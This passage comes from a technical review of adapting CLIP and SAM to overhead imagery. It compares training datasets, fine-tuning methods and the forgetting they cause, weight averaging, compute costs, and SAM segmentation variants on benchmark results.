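| SkyScript, best half | 2.6 million | 53.0 | 59.9 |

With ViT-L/14, training on LAION-RS produced a gain of 4.1 points, and training on SkyScript produced a gain of 6.2. LAION-RS, which consists of overhead images and captions that people had already put on the web, therefore achieved two thirds of SkyScript's improvement. In the 12-dataset comparison, it achieved just under 60%.

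The two-thirds figure depends heavily on EuroSAT, where LAION-RS raised accuracy by 12 points and SkyScript by 9. Without EuroSAT, LAION-RS accounts for about half of SkyScript's gain. With ViT-B/32, it accounts for only about a quarter. The starting weights may explain the ViT-B/32 result. Wang and colleagues began with a model already trained on LAION-2B, which contains LAION-RS, so training on those images again could only give them more weight.

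Nearly all of SkyScript's advantage over LAION-RS appears on two test datasets, PatternNet (8 points) and Million-AID (7 points). Training on either collection gives almost the same accuracy on AID, fMoW and RESISC45. The advantage doesn't come mainly from SkyScript's size, since a model trained on its best million pairs did almost as well as one trained on 2.6 million.

SkyScript's detailed tags help more with identifying an object's properties. Wang and colleagues collected images of roads from Google and Bing, excluded any roads that SkyScript covers, and asked the models to choose between five surface materials. The original ViT-L/14 was right 42.7% of the time, the LAION-RS version 53.4%, and SkyCLIP 67.5%. On roof shapes, with six options, they scored 37.5%, 40.5% and 46.8%. But the LAION-RS version was slightly better than SkyCLIP at grading the smoothness of roads.

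Training also improved results for classes that the captions didn't name. The team removed ten classes from SkyScript by filtering out their keywords, trained the model on the rest, and tested it on those ten. Accuracy rose from 93.6% to 96.1% on Million-AID and from 86.5% to 94.0% on PatternNet, which shows that the model learned something about overhead images beyond the names in its captions. However, CLIP was already good at these distinctively shaped classes, so it is unclear how well training would transfer to harder ones.

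### Which encoder has to change?

Wang and colleagues found that average accuracy fell as they froze more layers in either encoder during training, and that it fell further when the frozen layers were in the image encoder. They conclude that training has to adjust both CLIP's image and text embeddings, and that adjusting the image embeddings matters more.

This doesn't contradict the few-shot experiments, in which changing only the text side removed most of CLIP's errors, because the two kinds of training solve different problems. Prompt learning uses labelled images from the test dataset, so it can move the text embedding of each class to where that dataset's images are. Continued training has to work for class names that may not appear in its training data. Moving the text embedding of "vineyard" may not help with "orchard", but moving the embeddings of satellite images towards those of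 photographs of the same things could help with any word that CLIP can already match to photographs.

GRAFT is consistent with this explanation. It leaves the text encoder unchanged and trains only the satellite image encoder, yet it gained 10 points on EuroSAT with ViT-B/16.

### Newer models and other sensors

The satellite-adapted models in the 12-dataset comparison by Baltzi and colleagues all date from 2023. Among newer models, DGTRS-CLIP (2025) learns from both short and detailed captions, and GeoAlignCLIP (2026) matches text to both whole scenes and smaller regions. Neither was in the comparison, so their gains over the older models still need to be tested under the same conditions.

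OmniRSCLIP, from September 2026, addresses a limit that better captions can't remove, which is that CLIP accepts only three colour channels. The first layer of a Vision Transformer applies a separate filter to each channel of a patch and adds up the results. Miao, Yao and colleagues, who developed OmniRSCLIP, create a filter for any channel by mixing a shared set of $N$ basic filters:

$$W_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_{i,n}(\lambda)\,B_n$$

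Here $W_i$ is the filter for channel $i$, $B_n$ is a basic filter, and a small network calculates the weights $\alpha_{i,n}$ from $\lambda$, the wavelengths of all the channels. Each basic filter starts as the average of CLIP's three colour filters plus a little random noise, so the model keeps CLIP's sensitivity to edges and textures. One network can then process colour, infrared and radar images.

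OmniRSCLIP's developers report that it still performs well on ordinary colour images and extends CLIP to the other sensors. Some of its training data comes from existing datasets, so its scores on the usual benchmarks would need the same check for overlap as RemoteCLIP's.

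## What does fine-tuning CLIP on satellite data cost?

Fine-tuning CLIP on one satellite dataset can greatly improve its accuracy on that dataset, but it can also severely reduce its accuracy on photographs and other overhead images. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights can prevent most of this loss without further training, though it doesn't work for every encoder or training schedule. Finding suitable captions or labels is usually a bigger obstacle than computation.

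### Training on one satellite dataset

The most direct measurements come from the August 2026 study by Lösche and colleagues. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on BigEarthNet, whose Sentinel-2 images can each have several land-cover labels. They then tested the fine-tuned model on EuroSAT, RESISC45 and ImageNet without training on any of the three.

The study used federated learning, which lets organisations train a model together without sharing their images. Each of the eight simulated participants held BigEarthNet images from one country, such as Finland or Portugal. In every round, each participant trained a copy of the model for three passes over its images, then a server averaged the weights into a new shared model.

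The team compared five methods. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in both encoders, and two variants update only one encoder. CoOp learns a prompt of 61 vectors, and LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the frozen weights. With the team's settings, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + 2BA$$

where training changes only $A$ and $B$. A typical $W$ in the image encoder has about a million numbers, whereas its $A$ and $B$ together have 16,384.

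The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for BigEarthNet, where it gives micro-mAP. Micro-mAP pools the decisions across all labels, so common labels count most.

| Method | BigEarthNet | EuroSAT | RESISC45 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.2 | 44.8 | 69.2 | 75.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 78.3 | 40.0 | 15.4 | 7.8 |
| Image encoder only | 74.8 | 34.2 | 31.8 | 63.1 |
| Text encoder only | 68.8 | 45.5 | 54.9 | 61.9 |
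| CoOp | 66.5 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 23.5 |
| LoRA | 79.1 | 19.9 | 40.4 | 75.1 |

Full fine-tuning on satellite data tripled CLIP's score on BigEarthNet but cut its ImageNet accuracy to a tenth of what it had been. One passage of the paper gives the ImageNet loss as 29 points, but the table shows 68. The drop on RESISC45 is more worrying for people who work with overhead images, because the model became much worse at naming airports and harbours.

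LoRA scored highest on BigEarthNet and lost only half a point on ImageNet, but it lost 25 points on EuroSAT and 29 on RESISC45. Keeping CLIP's general ability therefore didn't prevent it from getting worse on other satellite data, even on EuroSAT, whose images come from the same satellites as BigEarthNet's.

The training task may explain part of the EuroSAT result. Training on BigEarthNet teaches a model to give high scores to every label that applies, while only one label per image is correct in EuroSAT. After LoRA training, the model often ranked the correct EuroSAT class highly but put another one first. The correct class was among the top five for 79.0% of images, compared with 88.0% before training and 50% for guessing.

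CoOp's losses, by contrast, come from its learned vectors, which suit BigEarthNet's labels but make a poor prompt for anything else. The image features can't have deteriorated because CoOp never changes the encoders, and removing the vectors restores the original CLIP exactly. CoOp's results also contradict the paper's statement that more flexible methods forget more, because CoOp trains the fewest parameters and has the second-largest loss on ImageNet.

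Training only the text encoder hurt performance on the other satellite datasets the least. Wang and colleagues found the image encoder more important when they trained on SkyScript, probably because SkyScript's varied captions require the model to learn much more than a single list of land-cover labels does.

The federated set-up limits how far these results generalise, because averaging models from eight countries could itself harm the weights, and the paper does not compare it with ordinary training on the pooled images. The table also gives one figure per method, without the variation between repeated runs. Above all, the team trained on a single dataset with a small vocabulary, so the results provide little evidence about training on millions of varied captions.

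### Why does CLIP forget?

Fine-tuning adjusts CLIP's weights to reduce errors on the satellite dataset. The same weights also help CLIP recognise dogs and teapots, but the dataset contains neither, so the training loss doesn't rise when CLIP gets worse at recognising them.

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, compared six common ways of fine-tuning CLIP. The methods that moved the weights or features further from the original model generally forgot more. The team therefore added a penalty for changing the features:

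$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \Phi(x_i)-\Phi_0(x_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the new task, $\Phi_0(x_i)$ and $\Phi(x_i)$ are the features of training image $x_i$ in the original and current models, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The features come from several layers, because preserving only the last layer's features didn't work well.

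The team used linear probes to measure forgetting in the image features alone. After fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT, the six existing methods lowered probe accuracy on eight other datasets by an average of 0.9 to 6.7 points. With the feature penalty, probe accuracy on those datasets rose by up to 1.3 points, while accuracy on EuroSAT stayed above 98%. The penalty preserved the features of ordinary photographs even though it used only EuroSAT images.

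Zero-shot accuracy can fall much further than these probe scores. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, also trained ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT. After full fine-tuning of the image encoder, the model kept 41% of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The studies used different training settings, but together they suggest that much of the apparent forgetting is again a mismatch between image features and text. Fine-tuning changes the image encoder but not the text encoder, so the old class sentences no longer fit the image features, even though those features still separate the classes.

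The same argument may explain why full fine-tuning did so badly in the BigEarthNet study. Training either encoder alone lowered the ImageNet score by 13 or 14 points, but training both lowered it by 68. An encoder trained alone has to stay compatible with the frozen one. When both are trained, they can fit BigEarthNet's labels while losing the alignment between images and text that worked for everything else.

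### Mixing the old and new weights

The simplest remedy is to average the original and fine-tuned models weight by weight. If $W_0$ holds the original weights and $W_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the mixed model is

$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,W_0 + \alpha\,W_1$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterwards becomes 0.25. The mixture is a single network with the same size and speed as the original. Choosing $\alpha$ requires no further training, only testing several mixtures on both the new task and an old one.

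Zavras and colleagues used this method, called PAINT, to fine-tune CLIP on BigEarthNet. They trained only the image encoder, for one pass over the data, and used the frozen text encoder's class embeddings as the classifier. This needs labels but no captions. The table gives ViT-L/14's mAP on BigEarthNet's 19 classes and its accuracy in per cent on the other two datasets.

| $\alpha$ | BigEarthNet | EuroSAT | ImageNet |
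|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 15.2 | 63.7 | 75.5 |
| 0.3 | 24.5 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| 0.5 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| 0.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 73.6 |
| 0.7 | 79.7 | 71.4 | 72.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.5 | 64.2 | 66.2 |

The equal mixture of the original and fully fine-tuned models scored 8.5 points higher than the original on EuroSAT, although the fine-tuning data didn't include EuroSAT, and only 1.3 points lower on ImageNet. It also beat the fully fine-tuned model on EuroSAT.

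Zavras and colleagues describe 0.5 as the best setting for both tasks, but 0.6 looks better for most users based on their results. Compared with 0.5, it scores 11 points higher on BigEarthNet, 0.6 points lower on ImageNet and 0.2 points lower on EuroSAT.

The gains on BigEarthNet are probably smaller than they look. All four encoders in the study score exactly 15.18 mAP before fine-tuning, which is very unlikely for four different models. Perhaps rounding gave every image the same score, in which case the mAP is only the share of images that contain each class, averaged over classes. On a newer version of the dataset, Lösche and colleagues measured 27.5 mAP for the ViT-L/14 without fine-tuning, also averaging over classes. The accuracies on EuroSAT and ImageNet differ between encoders as expected, so this problem doesn't seem to affect them.

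An equal mixture doesn't suit every encoder, as the next table shows. Each cell gives accuracy for the original model, the equal mixture and the fine-tuned model.

| Encoder | EuroSAT | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 44.5 / 58.4 / 17.2 | 63.3 / 59.6 / 50.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 53.8 / 45.1 / 40.4 | 68.4 / 63.8 / 16.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 63.7 / 72.3 / 64.2 | 75.5 / 74.2 / 66.2 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 62.9 / 68.2 / 54.8 | 76.5 / 75.3 / 66.5 |

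The large encoders forgot least. Mukhoti and colleagues also found that larger models forget less when fine-tuned on ImageNet. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because ViT-B/16 lost 52 points on ImageNet, while ViT-B/32, which is nearly the same size, lost 13. For ViT-B/16, the equal mixture was worse than the original on both datasets.

The amount of training matters too. When Lösche and colleagues applied PAINT to their fully fine-tuned model, mixing in even a small share of the new weights lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than 1%, the original method's limit. Stopping the training earlier gave a better compromise. They had trained both encoders, and for longer, so the original and fine-tuned weights were probably much further apart. Because neural networks aren't linear, a mix of two distant sets of weights isn't guaranteed to work well.

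Their result for the image encoder alone, 63.1% on ImageNet, is close to Zavras and colleagues' 66.2%. This suggests that federated averaging wasn't the main cause of the drop to 7.8%.

Zavras and colleagues also trained a separate small encoder on all of Sentinel-2's bands to match the mixed CLIP model's embeddings and predict BigEarthNet's labels. With ViT-B/32 as the teacher, it reached 74.6 mAP on BigEarthNet but only 23.8% on EuroSAT, where its teacher scored 58.4%. They attribute the low EuroSAT score to training only on BigEarthNet, which has several labels per image. This supports the same explanation for LoRA's poor result on EuroSAT.

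### Can a user spot forgetting during training?

Xia tested whether unlabelled images from the new dataset can reveal forgetting before training ends. The best signal was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same images. For each pair of images $i$ and $j$, let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of their features in the original model, after subtracting the mean feature, and let $K'_{ij}$ be the same for the model in training. Then

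$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K'^{\,2}_{ij}}}$$

A value of 1 means the two models produce the same pattern of similarities. Xia averaged the measure across all 12 layers of the image encoder.

The main experiment consisted of 48 training runs on EuroSAT and a dataset of pet photographs, covering four learning rates and both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Ranking the runs by CKA after the first of six passes over the data gave almost the same order as ranking them by the zero-shot accuracy they kept at the end, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The result also held on two other datasets, one of textures and one of traffic signs.

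CKA is less helpful for choosing between good runs. Among the EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, selecting by CKA gave a run that kept 50% of the CIFAR-100 accuracy, while a random pick would keep 41% on average. Testing on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images predicted the final order slightly better than CKA did. Such photographs are freely available, so a user who cares about general accuracy can test it after the first pass. CKA is more useful when there are no labelled examples for the abilities the user wants to preserve.

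The same study shows how much accuracy each gentler method gives up on EuroSAT. These are the results for ViT-B/32 with 1,600 training images.

| Method | EuroSAT accuracy | Share of CIFAR-100 accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 85.1% | 100% |
| Last layer only | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| LoRA | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Full fine-tuning of the image encoder | 97.2% | 41.2% |
| Equal mixture of original and fine-tuned weights | 94.5% | 90.8% |

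LoRA and the equal mixture perform about equally well. Both lose 2 to 3 points on EuroSAT but keep more than twice as much of the old accuracy. The learning rate also has a large effect. With full fine-tuning, the share of accuracy kept fell from 55% at the lowest rate to under 4% at the highest. Xia used small training sets and only base-size encoders, so the exact figures may not hold for ViT-L/14.

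### Does broad satellite training forget less?

RemoteCLIP, GeoRSCLIP and SkyCLIP learned from far more varied text than BigEarthNet's labels, so they may have forgotten less. There don't seem to be published ImageNet scores for these models that would settle the matter. *Enhancing Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models Through MLLM...* reports that their developers all updated every weight.

Varied captions should reduce forgetting, because a text encoder trained on thousands of terms can't specialise in just 19. All three models use the same contrastive loss as the original CLIP, but this isn't enough to prevent forgetting by itself. Of the six existing methods that Mukhoti and colleagues tested on EuroSAT, the one that fine-tuned both encoders with this loss caused the most forgetting. However, that training used only ten class names, so the result is weak evidence about SkyCLIP.

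Results on other overhead images give indirect evidence. Baltzi and colleagues found that SkyCLIP's ViT-L/14 beat the original CLIP on all 12 datasets they compared, so its training evidently did little harm on overhead images. RemoteCLIP, with its smaller vocabulary, did worse. Wang and colleagues found that its ViT-L/14 scored 16.8% on fMoW, down from 26.2% for the original CLIP, and 47.2% on Million-AID, down from 57.9%. SkyCLIP's smaller version also got worse at naming roof shapes, falling from 31.5% to 26.0%. None of these results measure accuracy on ordinary photographs, but testing the models on ImageNet would take little compute.

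### Computation, captions and storage

Lösche and colleagues also counted the parameters and arithmetic operations for each method. The last column applies if the software stores and reuses the output of any frozen encoder.

| Method | Trained parameters | Operations per forward pass | With stored outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 427.6 million | 543 billion | 543 billion |
| Image encoder only | 304.0 million | 543 billion | 156 billion |
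| Text encoder only | 123.7 million | 543 billion | 388 billion |
| CoOp | about 47,000 | 404 billion | 249 billion |
| LoRA | 1.08 million | 545 billion | 545 billion |

LoRA trains 400 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning but needs slightly more operations, because every image still passes through the whole network and the added matrices. It mainly saves memory. Training with AdamW, the algorithm used in this study, requires storing a gradient and two extra numbers for each trained weight. At 4 bytes per number, these and the model's weights take up about 6.8 GB for full fine-tuning and 1.7 GB for LoRA, not counting the intermediate results for each image. In federated training, LoRA also reduces the data each participant sends per round from 1.7 GB to about 4 MB.

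The text encoder accounts for more of the computation in the table because the table counts one image at a time. The class sentences are the same for every image, so the software can encode them once for a whole batch. With 128 images per batch, the image encoder would then account for about 98% of the operations. Freezing the image encoder and storing its embeddings would save nearly all the computation, so text-side methods can need much less than the table suggests.

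Broad training needs more equipment, but still only a modest amount. Wang and colleagues trained SkyCLIP on four Nvidia A100 graphics cards, making 20 passes through 2.6 million pairs. Lösche and colleagues used a single A100.

Text is harder to get. *RemoteCLIP* says that paying people to write captions would be very expensive and that the captions' quality and diversity would be hard to guarantee. Fine-tuning on labels requires no captions, but it ties the model to one list of classes, and the BigEarthNet models that forgot so much were fine-tuned this way.

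Keeping the original CLIP alongside a fine-tuned copy takes another 1.7 GB of storage, which is trivial. With LoRA or CoOp, the user stores only a small extra file and can switch the adaptation on or off. Large image archives are a bigger concern, because changing the image encoder means recomputing every image embedding stored for text search. Methods that change only the text side leave those embeddings valid.

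### When does forgetting matter for mapping land?

A user with a fixed list of classes, one type of sensor and enough labelled images can ignore a drop in ImageNet accuracy. A model used only to sort Sentinel-2 tiles into 19 land-cover types does not need to recognise dogs, and the original CLIP remains available for other work. Such a user may not even need to fine-tune CLIP, since a linear probe on the largest frozen model reached 98.1% on EuroSAT.

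Forgetting starts to matter when the classes, sensor or resolution change. CLIP's main attraction is that a user can type "solar farm" or "flooded field" without collecting labelled examples, but a model specialised in 19 labels may no longer match those words to the right images. RESISC45 has sharper images than BigEarthNet and different classes, and every method in the federated study lost at least 14 points on it.

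CLIP's general ability is also directly useful for some mapping work. Drone images taken at a slant resemble ordinary photographs, and some projects combine satellite images with pictures from the ground. Searching a mixed archive like this requires either one model that handles both kinds of image or two models with separate embeddings.

For someone who works only with overhead images, a second overhead dataset with different classes tests for forgetting better than ImageNet does. After fine-tuning with LoRA, accuracy fell by only half a point on ImageNet but by more than half on EuroSAT.

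## What does it take to adapt SAM to overhead images?

About a hundred outlined objects can be enough to adapt SAM to a new kind of object in overhead images, and training usually changes only a small part of the model. With so few labels, an adapted SAM generally performs better than a conventional network trained on the same labels. This advantage seems to shrink with more labels, though the evidence is limited.

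There are four main ways to adapt SAM, and they differ in which part they train.

| Approach | What goes in | What training changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder tuning | an image and a prompt | the mask decoder, often with the prompt encoders | masks of the prompted object |
| Adapters or LoRA | an image, usually with a prompt | small additions to the image encoder and sometimes other parts | masks of the prompted object |
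| Learned prompts | an image only | a new module that produces the prompts, and the mask decoder | masks with class names from a fixed list |
| A new model | an image and a phrase | an entire network | one mask of everything the phrase describes |

### Tuning the mask decoder

In their comparison of phrases and boxes, Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues also tuned SAM 3 on 100, 200 or 300 outlined objects. They trained the mask decoder and the prompt encoders, but froze the image encoder and the part that locates objects. As a baseline, they trained a U-Net on the same labels, starting from an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet.

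The table gives IoU in per cent. For SAM 3, it includes only the runs prompted with a phrase. It leaves out the runs prompted with boxes because the boxes came from the true masks, and the U-Net was given no such information.

| Target | Model | Untuned | 100 objects | 200 objects | 300 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | SAM 3 | 69.9 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Houses | U-Net | – | 79.0 | 81.7 | 60.5 |
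| Solar panels | SAM 3 | 55.6 | 71.7 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
| Solar panels | U-Net | – | 58.2 | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| Sinkholes | SAM 3 | 8.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 | 37.6 |
| Sinkholes | U-Net | – | 29.3 | 27.7 | 32.4 |

The paper gives an IoU of 79.0 for SAM 3 on 100 solar panels, but that number is the recall, repeated by mistake. The F1 score implies an IoU of 71.7.

SAM 3 beats the U-Net in every comparison, and most of its improvement comes from the first 100 labeled objects. On solar panels, its lead falls from 13.5 points with 100 objects to under 5 with 300, so the U-Net might catch up with several hundred more. On houses, the lead is only 2 points with 200 objects. The U-Net's sharp drop with 300 houses looks like a failed training run, since its precision fell from 92% to 62%, so it is weak evidence about the value of more labels.

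The label counts are also somewhat too low, because each run used a validation set as large as its training set, in addition to the 50 images used to choose the phrase.

A larger study of solar panels in the Negev desert, *Evaluating Semantic and Spatial Guidance for Foundation Model Segmentation of Small-Scale PV* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding. It had more than 20,000 annotated panels from seven different years, but SAM 3 made most of its gains with the first few hundred samples. After tuning, phrases were still the weakest prompt and the most sensitive to changes in the images. Phrases and boxes together worked best.

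### Adapters and LoRA

Other methods freeze SAM's original weights and add small trainable parts to its image encoder. *RSAM-Seg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) places these parts, called adapters, inside and between the encoder's transformer blocks. The adapters use edges and other fine detail to produce prompts from the image itself, so users don't need to supply them by clicking.

*ReSAM* (2025) applies LoRA to the encoder's attention layers and needs only points as labels. SAM first outlines the objects in a slightly altered copy of each image, then learns to produce the same masks on a copy with strongly changed colours, brightness and shadows. This saves a lot of manual outlining, but SAM could also learn to repeat its own mistakes.

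*How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (Kazakov, Javat and Cakir, November 2026) is the most careful comparison of ways to tune SAM 3. It tested five methods on five datasets, one of which, LoveDA, consists of overhead images. The model received an image and a class name and had to return a mask for that class. On LoveDA, the untuned SAM 3 had an IoU of 43.0%. LoRA raised it to 49.5% by training 4.3 million parameters, and full fine-tuning raised it to 51.5% by training all 840 million.

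On LoveDA, LoRA achieved about three quarters of the gain from full fine-tuning while training half a per cent of the parameters. On the other four datasets, which contain medical scans and photographs of materials, it beat full fine-tuning. The LoveDA scores are probably a little high, because the team used the same validation images to choose the best version of each model and to score it. They didn't train a conventional network for comparison, so we can't tell whether SAM 3 was worth using.

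All the models lost accuracy when trained on LoveDA's urban images and tested on its rural ones. Full fine-tuning still scored highest, but LoRA lost the least accuracy.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA reached similar scores by changing different parts of SAM 3. With full fine-tuning, 77% of the squared change in the weights examined was in the part that locates objects, while with LoRA, 62% was in the image encoder. The part that changes most during training therefore does not reliably show which part was originally at fault.

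### Learning to produce the prompts

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RSPrompter*, trained a module that finds the objects for SAM and also names them:

1. SAM's frozen image encoder processes the image, and a small network collects features from every second layer.
2. The new module finds candidate objects. For each one, it outputs a class and five prompt embeddings, which take the place of a user's encoded points or box.
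3. SAM's mask decoder, trained together with the module, turns each set of five embeddings into a mask.

The table compares the version of RSPrompter that produced the best masks with ten conventional networks and with simpler ways of using SAM. The scores are mask AP, which is mAP for outlines.

| Method | WHU (buildings) | NWPU VHR-10 (ten kinds of object) | SSDD (ships in radar images) |
|---|---|---|---|
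| Best conventional network | 69.2 | 60.9 | 64.9 |
| SAM's automatic masks, labelled by a trained classifier | 49.3 | 44.0 | 47.5 |
| SAM, with boxes from a trained detector | 61.8 | 51.5 | 46.0 |
| SAM's frozen encoder with a trained Mask2Former head | 71.1 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| RSPrompter | 72.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Untuned SAM does worse than the conventional networks, even when a trained detector supplies its boxes. Replacing those boxes with perfect ones raised mask AP on NWPU VHR-10 only from 51.5 to 52.6, so the detector isn't the main problem. SAM's outlines often don't match the labels closely enough to meet the strict IoU thresholds.

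Training SAM's decoder closes much of the gap between web photographs and overhead images. When Chen and colleagues froze the decoder, RSPrompter's score on NWPU VHR-10 fell from 67.5 to 59.5. The image encoder was frozen throughout, so its features must already contain most of what the decoder needs to draw the outlines. Part of the gain probably comes from the decoder learning the annotators' habits, such as whether they include a ship's shadow in its outline.

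The frozen encoder also accounts for most of RSPrompter's lead over conventional networks. An ordinary Mask2Former scored 58.8 on NWPU VHR-10. Giving it SAM's features raised the score to 64.3, and RSPrompter's learned prompts added another 3.2 points.

RSPrompter's lead over the best conventional network was largest on NWPU VHR-10 (6.6 points), which has at most 640 training images, and smaller on WHU (3.3 points), which has 4,736. The lead may shrink as the number of labels grows, but that wouldn't explain why it was smallest on SSDD, which has only 928 training images. Perhaps the lead was small there because SSDD's radar images look so different from SAM's training photographs.

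### Using SAM to make the labels

SAM can also produce training masks for a conventional network. Many overhead datasets have boxes but no outlines, because boxes are much quicker to draw. *SAMRS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave SAM the boxes from three such datasets, DOTA, DIOR and FAIR1M, and assigned each box's class to the resulting mask. This produced 1.67 million masks on 105,090 images.

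They chose the prompt by testing SAM on 124 ship images with hand-drawn outlines. The mean IoU per ship was 90.0% with a box and 16.1% with a point at the ship's centre. Adding the point to the box lowered the score to 86.7%. FAIR1M has only tilted boxes, which SAM doesn't accept, so the team drew an upright box around each tilted one. This gave a mean IoU of 88.9% on the ships.

Those figures are the only check on the labels, and they don't cover the other classes. Bridges, golf courses and train stations are harder to outline from a box than a ship at sea, which is compact and has a clear edge. SAM's poor performance on roads suggests that the masks for these harder classes contain larger errors. The team could have checked 15 classes against iSAID's outlines of objects in DOTA images, but doesn't report doing so.

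Even for the ships, IoU drops from 90.0% to 79.4% when all the pixels are pooled, so the errors must be concentrated in large ships or in masks that extend far beyond a ship. Mistakes in the source datasets also carry over to the masks, and an object without a box gets no mask.

Despite these errors, the masks helped when good labels were scarce. Pretraining a U-Net on SAMRS before training it on Potsdam, a set of very sharp aerial images, raised the mean F1 score from 65.7% to 69.7% with 1% of Potsdam's labels. The score rose from 80.5% to 81.8% with 5% of the labels, and from 90.5% to 90.8% with all of them.

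The gains on iSAID were larger, at 13 points with 5% of the labels, but less reliable, because the pretraining images probably included some of iSAID's test images. Pretraining on SAMRS also lowered some scores. Mask2Former's F1 score on Potsdam fell from 86.9% to 69.9%, and a network called UperNet lost 4 points on iSAID.

### Training a new model on satellite masks and text

In *RemoteSAM*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the SAMRS software to help build a dataset for a model that accepts text. Despite its name, RemoteSAM contains none of SAM's weights. It uses the design of an earlier model, RMSIN, with a Swin Transformer as the image encoder and BERT as the text encoder. It takes an image and a phrase such as "airplane in the image" and outputs one mask covering everything that matches the phrase.

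RemoteSAM's training set has 270,000 combinations of image, text and mask, in 297 categories. Some come from existing datasets. For others, a vision-language model described the scenes, several segmentation models drew the masks, and SigLIP2 removed masks that didn't match their text. The set also pairs images with the names of absent objects and an empty mask, which teaches RemoteSAM to return an empty mask when the image doesn't contain the named object.

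RemoteSAM has no untuned version to compare it with, but RMSIN is a close substitute because it has the same design. On Vaihingen, an aerial dataset that neither model was trained on, RMSIN scored 2.2 mIoU and RemoteSAM scored 46.0. RemoteSAM's much broader training data probably explains most of that difference. SegEarth-OV, a CLIP-based method that needs no training, scored 29.1 on Vaihingen but beat RemoteSAM on the drone images of UDD5, 50.6 to 45.6.

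RemoteSAM also came close to conventional supervised networks on iSAID. It scored 64.7 mIoU as released and 67.0 after further training on that dataset, compared with 67.2 for the best specialised network. The 64.7 isn't a zero-shot result, because RemoteSAM's training data included iSAID.

### An independent test in Bavaria

The clearest independent test of RemoteSAM comes from the Technical University of Munich. *Investigating the Generalizability of Segment Anything Model for Large-Scale Geospatial Segmentation* (Mansour, Walther and colleagues, AGILE 2026) compares RemoteSAM with several ways of using SAM on two sets of images from Upper Bavaria, with labels from OpenStreetMap. One has 4,650 aerial images of buildings at 0.4 m per pixel, and the other has 312 Sentinel-2 images of lakes and rivers at 10 m.

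The team didn't fine-tune any of the large models. The table gives pixel-level F1 scores for each method's best wording and settings. In the rows with true prompts, the scores in brackets are from before the team removed oversized masks.

| Method | Buildings | Water |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, true box | 0.842 | 0.777 (0.432) |
| SAM, one true point | 0.752 | 0.775 (0.069) |
| SAM, two random true points | 0.781 | 0.797 (0.079) |
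| SAM, boxes from Grounding DINO | 0.597 | 0.099 |
| Automatic masks, labelled by CLIP | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Automatic masks, CLIP with eight labelled examples | 0.617 | 0.235 |
| Automatic masks, RemoteCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.482 | 0.614 |
| Automatic masks, RemoteCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.668 | 0.433 |
| RemoteSAM | 0.537 | 0.265 |

The high scores for water depend on a filter that removes every mask more than five times as large as the true one. No user could apply this filter, because it requires knowing the true mask. Without the filter, SAM usually outlines the surrounding land when given a point on a stream, and the F1 score drops below 0.1. The water dataset's own trained network scores above 0.8 without prompts, although it also uses bands beyond visible light. The filter also raised the scores for buildings with point prompts by about 0.3.

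Grounding DINO often drew a box around the whole image. Discarding those boxes, which needs no labels, raised the score for buildings from 0.139 to 0.597. It helped little with water, for which the best text prompt was "blue surface".

RemoteSAM did slightly worse on buildings than Grounding DINO with SAM, which Mansour and colleagues call unexpected because RemoteSAM's training data contains so many buildings. Its score for water depended heavily on the prompt's wording, ranging from 0.265 with "water body" to 0.022 with "water" and 0.007 with a list of lake, river and stream. RemoteSAM learned from phrases that end in "in the image", and the researchers don't mention whether the software added those words, so the wording may have put it at a disadvantage.

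The team concludes that models trained on satellite images help only in some settings and are not required. That fits RemoteSAM, but the best automatic result on each dataset came from RemoteCLIP, which only names the segments that the original SAM draws. Adapting the model that names segments therefore seems more useful here than replacing SAM.

Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the larger RemoteCLIP was better on buildings and the smaller one on water, and the ordinary CLIP in the test was a different size from both. Training CLIP on eight labelled examples per class took seconds and made it nearly as good as the larger RemoteCLIP on buildings, but made it worse on water than before. All the automatic scores for buildings are also somewhat inflated, because the team left out images without buildings, where every detection would have been a false alarm.

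### What adaptation costs

Labelled outlines are the main expense for most users adapting SAM. *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* ruled out retraining all of SAM on avalanches because too few labelled images and too little computing power were available. An earlier project had retrained both the encoder and the decoder for medical scans, but with a very large labelled set.

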